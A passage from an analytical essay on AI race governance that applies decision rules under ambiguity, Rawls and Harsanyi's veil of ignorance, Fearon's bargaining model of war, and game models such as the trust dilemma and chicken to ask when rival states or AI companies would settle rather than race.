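| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.7 | 55 | Settle | Race | Race |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.95 | 42.5 | Settle | Attack | Race |
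| Smooth, square root | 62.5 | Race | Race | Race |
| Smooth, logarithm | 60 | Tie | Race | Race |
| Smooth, reciprocal | 55.4 | Settle | Race | Race |

The claim that "minimax regret favours a settlement", or that caution does, therefore leaves out most of what determines the answer. Two versions of minimax regret give different answers about the same firm share, and several rules that favour accepting it also favour an attack when the promise is doubtful and the attack can't fail. An adviser who quotes one rule should at least say which options they compared, whether they used outcomes or probabilities, and how large a share would change the advice. If a second reasonable rule gives a different answer, choosing between the rules is a judgment about how much risk to accept, and the adviser should defend it as one.

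With these payoffs, no rule in the table selects the doubtful settlement outright, and all of them accept a firm share worth a little over 65. A negotiator who could make the promise firm and raise the offer from 60 to 66 wouldn't need to know which of these rules the other side was using.

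## The argument from not knowing who will lead

An actor using any of the rules compared above knows which side it is on. To work out what is fair, philosophers have instead considered which arrangement people would accept if they didn't know whether they would end up ahead or behind. This kind of argument is evidence about which terms people could defend to everyone affected, including countries with no AI project of their own, but it can't predict what governments will do. Critics can test it by examining its premises and looking for cases where its conclusion seems absurd. In practice, actors may also find it easiest to agree while nobody knows who will win.

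### Rawls and Harsanyi behind the veil

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". In this "original position", they don't know their wealth, class, talents or aims in life. They want the best for themselves, but they can't tell which principles would favour them, so they have to consider everyone's position. Rawls argued that they would use maximin and choose the society whose worst position is best, as if an enemy were going to assign their place.

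Rawls didn't recommend maximin for most decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists three conditions that he thought could make it reasonable:

1. The chooser has no basis, or a very insecure one, for estimating probabilities.
2. Maximin secures an acceptable minimum, and the chooser cares relatively little about gains above it.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

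Rawls later said that the first condition plays only a minor role. His case rests mainly on the stakes, since people in the original position choose once, for life, and can't renegotiate.

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar veil in the 1950s, before Rawls did, but with probabilities. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of becoming any of the *n* people in a society and maximizes expected utility, which is then

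(1/*n*) × (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ).

Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being anyone in the society, which makes a person's expected utility equal to the society's average utility. Rawls left probabilities out, so he reached a different principle from nearly the same thought experiment.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) objected that following maximin consistently would rule out ordinary small risks, such as crossing a street. In his example, someone in New York can have a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires flying there. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires choosing the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is.

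Another of Harsanyi's examples concerns fairness. Two patients have pneumonia, and a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. If the doctor has to give priority to whoever is worst off, the patient with cancer gets the drug.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separated maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and gave reasons for the fairness standard that don't depend on the choice rule. The flight to Chicago example is an objection only to the choice rule. Rawls answered examples like the doctor's by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for designing a society's institutions. Harsanyi called this defence inept. A country that allocates medical care among hundreds of thousands of patients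 faces the doctor's question on a large scale, and Harsanyi asked how many people a decision must affect before different moral principles apply.

Rawls's three conditions are a better defence than the appeal to scale. The traveller has accident statistics and cares a great deal about the better job, so the first two conditions fail and Rawls wouldn't recommend maximin either. But this reply also narrows the argument, because anyone who applies it to AI has to show that the conditions hold there.

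*The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler 2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what the veil should represent, not about decision theory. Rawls left out probabilities to represent people as autonomous and bound by reciprocity, while Harsanyi assigned equal chances to express an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. If so, a calculation can show when the choice of veil matters in an AI race, but not which veil is right.

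### Leader, follower or bystander

Suppose three countries of equal size don't know which of them will lead in AI, which will follow and which will be a bystander. They can race, with the winner taking most of the gains, or agree on shares in advance. Suppose also that the agreement would slow progress enough to reduce the total gains to a little over half of what a race would produce, which makes the case for sharing harder. The numbers are illustrative and measure resources, unlike those in the running example, which measure utilities.

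| Regime | Leader | Follower | Bystander | Average | Minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Winner takes most | 100 | 10 | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| Agreed shares | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

A country that follows Rawls's reasoning compares 1 with 10 and chooses agreed shares. A country that follows Harsanyi's reasoning and values resources in proportion to their amount compares 37 with 20 and chooses the race.

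If extra resources are worth less to those who already have a lot, the average changes. The next table gives the guaranteed amount that a country would value as much as an equal chance of each position.

| How a country values resources | Winner takes most | Agreed shares |
|---|---:|---:|
| In proportion to the amount, *x* | 37 | 20 |
| Square root, √*x* | 22.3 | 19.1 |
| Logarithm, ln *x* | 10 | 18.2 |
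| Reciprocal, −1/*x* | 2.7 | 16.4 |

The preference switches to sharing when relative risk aversion exceeds about 0.62, which lies between the values for square-root utility (0.5) and logarithmic utility (1). With logarithmic utility, which Drexler uses, Harsanyi's reasoning therefore leads to the same choice as Rawls's, even though sharing reduces the total by almost half. As risk aversion rises without limit, the two figures fall towards 1 and 10, the minimums that Rawls would compare.

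Assuming that the countries have equal populations also favours the race. Harsanyi assigns an equal chance of being each person, and most people live in countries that will probably be bystanders. If the leader has 5% of the three countries' population, the follower 15% and the bystander 80%, and each country divides its resources evenly among its people, the switch comes at a relative risk aversion of only about 0.31.

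Maxmin expected utility allows for cases between the two veils. Suppose a country considers every assignment of probabilities that gives each position at least *m*. If *m* is one third, only equal probabilities remain, as in Harsanyi's version. If *m* is 0, the country may have to treat the worst position as certain, as in Rawls's. With three equal countries and resources valued in proportion to their amount, a maxmin country chooses agreed shares when *m* is below about 11.5%. It can therefore know something about its prospects and still choose agreed shares, as long as its set of priors includes an almost 80% chance of ending up as the bystander.

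Rawls and Harsanyi can agree that countries should settle and still disagree about the terms. Suppose a second agreement gives the leader 12, the follower 12 and the bystander 11. Maximin ranks it above the first because the bystander gains 1, even though the leader loses 18 and the follower loses 8. With logarithmic utility, a country with an equal chance of each position would value the second agreement at 11.7 and the first at 18.2. Harsanyi complained about this kind of sacrifice, saying that maximin would let even a trivial interest of the worst-off person override everyone else's most important ones.

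### Do Rawls's conditions hold for AI?

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's three conditions into a policy rule that people should take precautions against the worst case when all three hold and the threat is realistic. His opening example, as Sunstein recounts it, is a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. In one, a person gets either $100 or a bullet, and in the other, either $50 or a slap on the wrist. The second looks like the obvious choice because the extra $50 isn't worth the danger.

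Gardiner thought that climate change met the conditions, partly because he expected that the world economy could absorb the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that a society could hardly care "very little" about costs that large. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects instead that people take many kinds of precaution that can't be ranked from weak to strong, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single principle.

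For AI, the first condition is only partly met, because near-term computing power is much easier to estimate than lasting dominance. That may not matter much if Rawls was right to call this condition minor.

The second condition depends on who is choosing. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, think most people's desire for power diminishes quickly. They expect most would rather have certain control of their own life than a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They also calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. Many people with that income would care little about getting more, but a government that wants dominance for its own sake would still care a great deal.

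The minimum must also be secure. If the other side might break its promise, or a secret project might destroy everyone, a settlement doesn't guarantee an outcome acceptable to anyone. The third condition is then easy to meet, because a race could end in subjugation or extinction, but the second isn't met. Gardiner's principle therefore can't be used to choose between options that might all end in the same catastrophe.

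The conditions fit a bystander best, because it has almost no chance of winning a race and so gives up little by avoiding one, but could lose everything in a disaster it had no part in causing. They fit the likely leader worst, because it could gain much more than the agreed minimum.

Rawls's argument may also not cover these parties. The people in his original position choose principles for the main institutions of a single, self-contained society, whereas an AI settlement would be between states or companies. Philosophers disagree about whether private companies belong among those institutions. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some include only institutions with legal powers of coercion.

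### Is anyone still behind the veil?

Rawls's choosers are imaginary, so news about AI development can't lift their veil of ignorance. The practical case for an early agreement depends on real actors not knowing how they will fare. Bostrom and colleagues argue that this is partly true, because nobody is sure when, where or by whom advanced AI will be created. Most actors would then benefit from something like insurance, in which the winner shares some of the gains. This argument is closer to Harsanyi's reasoning than to Rawls's, because it relies on diminishing returns to wealth rather than on the worst case.

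Bostrom and colleagues concede that some places are less likely than others to produce the winner. As of late 2026, that is true of most of the world, since few governments other than those of the United States and China can seriously expect to lead.

Even partial knowledge of its position can reverse a country's choice. Suppose a country in the three-position example knows that it will be either the leader or the follower. With logarithmic utility and even odds, it values the race as much as a guaranteed 31.6 and the agreed shares as much as a guaranteed 24.5, so it races. It would race at any chance of leading above about 37%. A maxmin country with the running example's range of 0.4 to 0.9 also races, because even the low end of that range is above 37%. Only a country using maximin still settles, because the follower gets 10 in the race and 20 in the settlement.

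In this example, much of the case for a settlement behind the full veil came from the possibility of being a bystander. The two countries whose consent matters most can rule out that possibility, while the bystanders would gladly sign but have little to offer in return.

The Windfall Clause relies on companies' ignorance at an earlier stage, since O'Keefe and colleagues want AI companies to sign before any of them earns enormous profits. A company that thinks it has a 1% chance of owing the $488 billion in their example, and otherwise expects to owe nothing, faces an expected cost of about $4.9 billion when it signs. If its chance rises to 50%, the expected cost becomes $244 billion. Waiting therefore makes signing much more expensive for the likely winner. Signing early avoids this problem, but someone still has to make the winner pay.

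The parties could try to preserve their ignorance on purpose. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* draws on Rawls's veil and on research into deliberate ignorance to look for ways to reduce bias. Blinding is practical when an employer can remove names from job applications, but a government can't easily forget how many chips it has, and a settlement may need inspections that reveal who is ahead. Negotiators could try to fix the shares before exchanging detailed information, but they would have to agree without knowing whether the other side's capabilities could be verified.

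Bostrom and colleagues also give a moral reason for sharing that would be just as strong if everyone knew who would win. They imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds a superintelligence that might destroy humanity, she bears part of the risk without having consented to it, so fairness requires that she receive part of the benefit if it goes well. But a leader that cares only about its own prospects, and not about fairness, has no reason to accept this argument.

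### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi predicted different choices, and researchers have tested their predictions in the laboratory. Early experiments were mostly about how to distribute income. Frohlich and colleagues found support for a mixed principle that guarantees everyone a minimum and otherwise seeks a high total. Most of the other studies found that people behind a veil give more priority to the worst off. Schildberg-Hörisch found that people did this more when their choice affected others than when it affected only themselves, so caution about their own fate can't fully explain it.

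Weidinger, McKee and colleagues applied the method to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), whose review of those experiments this account follows. Their five online studies had 2,508 participants. Participants harvested trees in groups of four, each with a different density of trees in their field, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. One principle was to help the members with the poorest fields. The other was to collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

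In the first four studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high behind the veil as without it. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil no longer had a statistically significant effect. Not knowing one's position may therefore change choices only when the descriptions of the options prompt people to think about fairness.

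Participants' attitudes to risk explained little of what they chose behind the veil. In the first study, these attitudes accounted for 6.5% of the variation, while mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51.2%. The fairness figure is harder to interpret, because participants explained their choices afterward and may have used fairness to justify decisions they made for other reasons. A random draw determined who got which field, so the odds were much closer to Harsanyi's equal chances than to the unknown odds of an AI race. Even so, most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst off.

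Once participants knew their positions, Weidinger and colleagues gave them a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some participants had chosen to help the worst off but now stood to gain from maximizing the harvest. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. For early agreements, this suggests that choosing before positions are known can make people more willing to keep to a fair arrangement. But the new round was hypothetical and the harvesting bonus was at most £1.50, so the result is weak evidence about how a government would act if it had to give up dominance.

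Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, and they suggest testing mixed ones like those Frohlich's participants preferred. In the three-position example, a mixed regime might let the countries race but require the leader to raise the bystander from 1 to 10. The leader would then have 91 and the other two 10 each.

With logarithmic utility, equal chances of these positions are worth 20.9, more than the 18.2 from agreed shares. Maximin rates the two regimes equally, although Rawls's tie-breaker, which compares the next-worst position, still favours agreed shares. Rawls's main argument gives less help here, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that maximin isn't a rational strategy even in the original position when every alternative guarantees basic liberties, equal opportunities and a social minimum. The remaining objections to the mixed regime are that the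 race itself is dangerous and that the winner, once it has won, could refuse to hand over 9 of its 100, which would return the bystander to 1.

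## Bargaining models with two cautious rivals

The running example has so far had one actor weighing a fixed offer. But two countries that already know who is ahead need terms that both prefer to racing. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) models two states that have to agree on the offer, and treats war as a failure to find a bargain. According to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025), in widely used textbooks this view has since replaced the older picture of states seeking victory.

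Two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 to each of them, and *x* is A's share. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A *c*₁ and B *c*₂, so it is worth *p* − *c*₁ to A and 1 − *p* − *c*₂ to B. Both therefore prefer a deal if

*p* − *c*₁ < *x* < *p* + *c*₂.

As long as fighting costs something, there is always at least one deal that both sides prefer to it. In Fearon's example, two people can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. An AI race needn't involve fighting, but its winner is also uncertain, and neither side gets back what it spends.

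### How caution widens the range

Fearon's states maximize expected utility, but suppose they use maxmin instead. As in the running example, A's chance of winning a race is between 0.4 and 0.9, and racing lowers each side's payoff by 0.05. A's worst case is a 0.4 chance of winning, so it accepts any share of at least 0.35. B's worst case is a 0.1 chance of winning, so it accepts any share of at least 0.05, which lets A have up to 0.95. If both sides maximized expected utility with a shared probability of 0.65 that A wins, they could agree only on shares for A between 0.60 and 0.70.

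In general, the maxmin range runs from *p*ₘᵢₙ − *c*₁ to *p*ₘₐₓ + *c*₂, and its width is

(*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*ₘᵢₙ) + *c*₁ + *c*₂.

The range of deals is wider by exactly the width of the ambiguity. It now includes an even split, which A would have rejected under expected utility. An even split is probably the simplest deal to announce.

A wide range of possible settlements leaves more to disagree about, though. If A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows that B uses maxmin, it can get 0.95. If A isn't sure what rule B uses, it must choose between a safe demand of 0.70 and a demand of 0.95 that only a cautious B would accept. An A that maximizes expected utility values the race at 0.60, so it makes the larger demand if it thinks the chance that B is cautious is above about 29%. A maxmin A values the race at 0.35, so it makes the larger demand only if it thinks that chance is above 58%.

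Fearon describes the same trade-off for a state that doesn't know its rival's costs of war. The state may accept some risk of war in return for better terms, and the rival has a reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight. A government that is privately cautious about an AI race would have a similar reason to sound confident.

### Why disagreement is different

Now suppose that A is sure its chance is 0.9 and B is sure that A's chance is 0.4. A demands at least 0.85 and B offers at most 0.45, so no deal is acceptable to both. The two numbers are the same as before, but each side now believes the one that favours it. The historian Geoffrey Blainey saw such mutual optimism as the usual beginning of a war.

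| How the sides judge A's chance of winning | Smallest share A accepts | Largest share B lets A have |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both use 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Both use maxmin with 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| A is sure of 0.9, B is sure of 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even if Japan attacked immediately. These estimates add up to nearly 1.5, so a deal could have existed only if the combined costs of war were at least about half the value of the prize. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it couldn't prove this without giving away its plans. An AI laboratory with a secret algorithm has much the same difficulty, because proving that it is ahead may show a rival how to catch up.

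Fearon doubts that mutual optimism is enough to explain a war between fully rational states. Following Harsanyi, he argues that two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, at least one must know something the other doesn't, and each should treat the other's confidence as a warning. War then needs a further explanation, such as the incentive to bluff. Fearon also considers that military analysts may disagree because the world is complicated, but he classes this as bounded rationality. Under maxmin, two sides facing a complicated world can instead recognize that the evidence supports a range of estimates, and neither picks the end it likes.

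Despite its title, the essay *Ambiguity causes conflict* doesn't contradict the widened range, because it is about disagreement. It argues that most wars start because the parties disagree about the balance of power, and that vague commitments by third parties are an important cause of that disagreement. Before the First World War, for example, Britain left it unclear whether it would fight alongside France. The French expected support, while German leaders thought British intervention was less likely. In a later comment, its author explains that an uncertain outcome wouldn't be a reason to fight if both sides agreed on the odds.

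If Germany and France had both used maxmin, Britain's vagueness would have led Germany to plan for British intervention and France to plan for fighting without Britain, giving both more reason to compromise. Whether vagueness leads to conflict therefore depends partly on whether governments resolve their doubts in their own favour.

### A deal that either side might break

Suppose next that each side intends to keep the agreement but fears that the other won't, and that a betrayed party gets 0. Let *q*ₘᵢₙ be the lowest admissible chance that the other side keeps its promise. Under maxmin, A accepts a share *x* if

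*q*ₘᵢₙ × *x* ≥ *p*ₘᵢₙ − *c*₁,

and B accepts if

*q*ₘᵢₙ × (1 − *x*) ≥ 1 − *p*ₘₐₓ − *c*₂.

Adding these together gives the condition for a deal to exist:

*q*ₘᵢₙ ≥ 1 − [(*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*ₘᵢₙ) + *c*₁ + *c*₂].

This condition is a new derivation from Fearon's model, not a published result. In the example, *q*ₘᵢₙ must be at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If both sides maximize expected utility using the same probabilities, ambiguity has no effect and the promise must have a 0.9 chance of being kept.

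In the running example, the chance that the promise is kept is between 0.5 and 1. Two maxmin parties can then agree on any share for A from 0.70 to 0.90, while two expected-utility parties using the midpoint of 0.75 can't agree on any share. The maxmin actor that earlier preferred racing to a doubtful share worth 60 would therefore have accepted a larger share, and a maxmin rival would have been willing to offer it.

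In this derivation, caution makes agreement easier if doubt about the race lowers the two sides' combined demands by more than doubt about the promise lowers the combined value of a deal. The first reduction is the full width of the range for A's chance of winning, here 0.5. The second is the distance from the middle of the promise's range to the bottom, here 0.25. If better evidence narrowed A's chance of winning to between 0.7 and 0.9, the first reduction would fall to 0.2, and caution would make agreement harder.

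Costs and ambiguity have the same effect in the condition. Suppose both sides agreed on a 0.65 chance for A but thought that racing would cost each of them 0.30 instead of 0.05, perhaps because of the danger of losing control. They would then accept the same deals as the two maxmin parties and need only a 0.4 chance that the promise would be kept. A negotiator might find it easier to persuade both governments that a race is dangerous than to change how they feel about unknown odds.

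### Changing the assumptions

These calculations assume that the parties value a share of the prize in proportion to its size. The table shows the results if each additional share is worth less to them than the last, or more. Winning everything is still worth 1, and the race still reduces each party's utility by 0.05.

| Value of a share *x* | Deals under expected utility | Chance of compliance needed | Deals under maxmin | Lowest chance of compliance needed |
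|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *x* | 0.60–0.70 | 0.90 | 0.35–0.95 | 0.40 |
| √*x* | 0.36–0.91 | 0.67 | 0.12 to almost 1 | 0.35 |
| *x*² | None | No chance is enough | 0.59–0.78 | 0.66 |

With diminishing returns (√*x*), expected-utility parties can already reach a wide range of deals, and a 0.75 chance of compliance is enough. Ambiguity aversion adds relatively little. It matters more in the last row, where each side cares about dominance so much that it would rather gamble on the whole prize than accept half. These parties race under expected utility even if the promise is firm, but they can still settle under maxmin. Fearon thinks few leaders are this willing to gamble, with Hitler as a possible exception.

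The prize might also be difficult to divide, as sole control of the most capable AI would be. Fearon replies that states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues, and could even draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently have done to allocate construction contracts. A lottery would suit two maxmin parties because it replaces unknown odds with known ones and avoids the cost of a race. In the example, they would accept any lottery that gave A a chance of between 0.35 and 0.95. They would still need a way to make the loser honour the result.

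If moving first improves a side's chance of winning, the range of deals in Fearon's model narrows by the difference between A's chance when it moves first and its chance when B does. A difference of more than 0.10 would leave no self-enforcing deal for the expected-utility parties. Maxmin parties can still agree until the difference exceeds 0.60, provided that moving first shifts the whole range of probabilities by the same amount. Shifting power can also lead to war, because a declining state may fight now to avoid the terms it would have to accept later. Under maxmin, such a state would be less willing to fight now if it were unsure how today's fight would go, but more willing if it were unsure how strong its rival would become.

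A betrayed party might still have something left. If it had 0.2, the required chance of compliance would fall from 0.4 to about 0.19 under maxmin, and from 0.9 to 0.83 under expected utility. And if only A could break the agreement, perhaps because only A was likely to become dominant, the figures would be about 0.08 and 0.75.

If the chance that the promise is kept is between 0.5 and 1, a deal exists when only B uses maxmin but not when only A does. B is behind, so its worst case cuts its value of racing by a larger proportion, from 0.30 to 0.05, compared with 0.60 to 0.35 for A. Caution in the trailing country does more to make a settlement possible, although it also lets the leader demand 80% to 90% of the prize.

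If both sides instead judge the race by their best case, A demands 0.85 and B offers 0.45, as under mutual optimism. They fail to agree even though they accept the same range of probabilities. Under alpha-maxmin, two sides with the same α can agree on a firm division whenever α is at least 0.4.

Leaders may also fail to see the ambiguity. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that leaders and their advisers often overstate how precise their information is, especially when they leave the people responsible for diplomacy out of the estimates or when leaders have no combat experience. Greater certainty can make war more likely. A government that became certain of 0.9, instead of considering the range from 0.4 to 0.9, would reject most of the deals that ambiguity had made possible.

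### What published models find

Timing can reverse the effect of uncertainty. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) models a government that offers rebels a share of a country's resources before a random shock changes the rebels' strength. After both sides see the shock, either can still choose to fight. With enough uncertainty, no offer can guarantee peace, even when the sides start out equal and the average shock is zero.

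In the running example, the parties might learn A's true chance after signing. If it were 0.9, A would need a share of at least 0.85 to keep the deal, and if it were 0.4, B would let A have no more than 0.45. No division satisfies both conditions, so a deal that uncertainty made possible could collapse once the uncertainty was resolved. A division could survive whatever they learned only if the range of probabilities were no wider than the combined costs, 0.10.

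In Taylor's model, the government offers enough to guarantee peace when uncertainty is low, and offers more as uncertainty grows. Above a certain level of uncertainty, it makes a smaller offer and risks war, and further uncertainty makes war more likely. The model assumes expected utility and known probabilities, so these results don't depend on anyone's attitude to ambiguity.

Lawsuits are a closer parallel to the two-sided bargain. *Confidence, Optimism, and Litigation* (Chappe and Giraud, 2014) models a plaintiff who doesn't know the chance of winning in court and a defendant who knows it and makes a single offer. For a given offer, greater ambiguity makes a pessimistic plaintiff more likely to accept, like the maxmin actor that prefers a guaranteed share to a race.

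But the defendant can adjust the offer to the plaintiff's attitude. Chappe and Giraud show that, in that case, more ambiguity makes settlement with pessimistic plaintiffs less likely if plaintiffs respond strongly to better offers. Caution can therefore widen the range of possible agreements without making agreement more likely. Very optimistic plaintiffs never settle if they overestimate their expected award by more than roughly the two sides' combined legal costs, which is the same condition as in mutual optimism.

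A better negotiating procedure would not always solve the problem. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, consider every possible procedure in which agreements are voluntary. They find that none can guarantee peace when states have private information about their strength and the costs of war are low enough. If the uncertainty is instead about the other side's costs, some procedures avoid war completely. A third party could also help by subsidizing a settlement. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, likewise conclude that no procedure can guarantee peace when information about the balance of power is unequal, and add that weak enforcement increases the danger.

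Fey and Ramsay assume that both states share a single prior. Their proof builds on a 1983 result by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for a good. In that setting, *Mechanism design with maxmin agents* (Wolitzky, 2016) identifies conditions under which maxmin traders can make every worthwhile trade, sometimes using only a reference price. This suggests that maxmin might also make peace easier to guarantee, but unlike a state, a buyer can't seize the good, so the result may not carry over.

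Historical data are consistent with caution. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, measured how hard it was to predict who would win a war, given the power of other states that might join in. They found that greater uncertainty went with less conflict. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports that the probability of conflict fell from 15.6% to 9.7% as uncertainty rose from the 10th to the 90th percentile, although some regional results were not statistically significant. The article describes this as ambiguity-averse behaviour, but states that dislike ordinary risk would behave similarly, and it is hard to tell the two apart from these data.

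If bargaining fails, ambiguity may still affect how hard the parties race. Kelsey and Melkonyan (2018), in *Contests with Ambiguity*, study contests such as patent races, in which all contestants spend resources but only one wins. Two equal rivals who could predict each other's spending would each spend a quarter of the prize's value. Ambiguity about the other's spending makes both spend less, because a pessimist expects the rival to spend so much that spending more would barely help, while an optimist expects to win by spending little.

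With more contestants, optimists can spend more than they would without ambiguity. In one of Kelsey and Melkonyan's examples, very optimistic players do so when there are between 4 and 16 of them. The two-player result might therefore fit the United States and China better than it fits the leading AI companies. Ambiguity about the prize can also reduce spending. *Contests with Ambiguous Prizes* (Deck, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people invested significantly less when the prize's value was ambiguous than when it was merely risky. If two countries spend less on a race, they save less by avoiding it, which narrows the part of the bargaining range that comes from costs.

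## Game models of racing when the rival's conduct is ambiguous

Until two bargaining rivals have a binding agreement, each has to guess whether the other will hold back. A company that delays its next training run is betting that its rivals will delay theirs.

Game theorists usually assume that players correctly predict what the others will do. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the others' actual choices, so no player gains by changing course alone. Correct prediction is a strong assumption for governments and companies that hide their plans from each other.

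### Equilibrium when players distrust their forecasts

Dow and Werlang (1994), in *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, defined an equilibrium for two players who each have a forecast of the other but don't fully trust it. An earlier version by Dow and Werlang (1993) shows that such an equilibrium exists however great the uncertainty. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2003), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, use a simple form of the idea. A pessimistic player rates each option by

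V = (1 − δ) × (payoff if the forecast is right) + δ × (worst payoff the rival could cause).

The weight δ runs from 0, which gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, to 1, where the player considers only the worst case. This rule is maxmin with a particular set of priors. For example, a player that expects its rival to pace itself considers every probability of pacing from 1 − δ to 1. Each player must still expect its rival to choose an action that is best for the rival, given the rival's own doubts.

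Eichberger and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that might enter a monopolist's market. If it enters, it earns *d* if the monopolist tolerates it and loses *L* if the monopolist starts a price war. A price war would hurt the monopolist too, so the firm rightly expects toleration. It still stays out if δ is at least *d*/(*d* + *L*). When the possible loss is three times the possible gain, a δ of one quarter is enough. The monopolist keeps its market because a price war is possible, even though neither side expects one. A country considering late entry into the AI race might hold back for the same reason.

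### Two games with opposite results

Whether distrust leads to racing depends on the payoffs. The table gives one player's payoffs in three symmetric games. "Pace" means developing slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

| Game | Both pace | Pace while the rival races | Race while the rival paces | Both race |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust dilemma | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
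| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, pacing is better than racing only if the rival also paces. A player that expects the rival to pace values pacing at 4(1 − δ) and racing at 3(1 − δ) + 2δ, so pacing is at least as good only while δ is at most 1/3. Mutual racing is an equilibrium at every δ, and it is the only one when δ exceeds 1/3. Both players may then race even though each wants to pace and expects the other to pace.

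In chicken, both players do worst when both race. Without ambiguity, one player races and the other paces. A player that expects its rival to pace values pacing at 3(1 − δ) + δ and racing at 4(1 − δ). When δ is above 1/2, pacing is better whatever a player expects its rival to do, so both pace. Distrust therefore leads to restraint in chicken, although it prevented restraint in the trust dilemma.

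Ambiguity about the rival makes no difference in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Racing yields a payoff exactly 1 higher than pacing whatever the rival does, so it is better at every δ. Ambiguity can matter if the players know they will play twice. Dow and Werlang show that the usual argument for racing in both rounds can fail when players are uncertain about each other. According to that argument, both players will race in the second round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the first.

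Actions are strategic complements if more of an action by one side makes it more attractive to the other, as racing does in the trust dilemma. They are strategic substitutes if it makes the action less attractive, as in chicken. In *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, Eichberger and Kelsey (2002) found that in a broad class of symmetric games where players benefit from each other's restraint, ambiguity reduces restraint if their choices are complements and increases it if they are substitutes. In one application, voluntary donations to a public good, people who fear that others will give little give more themselves, which reduces free-riding. Later researchers tested these predictions in laboratory experiments.

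Competition between firms shows both effects. In one of Eichberger and colleagues' models, two firms choose how much to produce, and each fears that the other will flood the market and drive the price to zero. If production costs are 20% of the highest price anyone would pay and δ is 0.5, each firm produces a quarter less than in the Nash equilibrium. That happens to be what the firms would produce as a cartel, though they have no agreement. But when firms compete by setting prices, the fear of being undercut makes both charge less.

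The outcome also depends on which player is cautious. In the trust dilemma, one player with a δ above 1/3 causes a race, because the other expects this and races too. In chicken, a player that is cautious alone gets 1 while its rival gets 4, so a government might gain by putting an optimist in charge. *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2006) extends the theory to players who give extra weight to the best case. An optimist who puts more than half the weight on the best case races in chicken whatever the forecast, and a rival who knows this gives way. Eichberger and colleagues find a similar advantage for firms whose owners hire managers more optimistic than themselves. But if both governments appoint such optimists, both race and get 0.

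These games also have opposite implications for diplomacy. Inspections and hotlines that lower δ make pacing easier in a trust dilemma, but in chicken they could remove the fear that restrains both sides. This is one reason a state might deliberately stay vague.

### Which game is the AI race?

None of the main recent models of an AI race assumes ambiguity aversion, but their payoffs show how distrust would affect the choice to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose between steady and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to *x*. If at least one accelerates, both bear a disaster cost *c*.

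Accelerating against a steady rival pays if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

When this holds, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger, they face a coordination game with the same structure as the trust dilemma, and both mutual steady development and mutual acceleration are equilibria.

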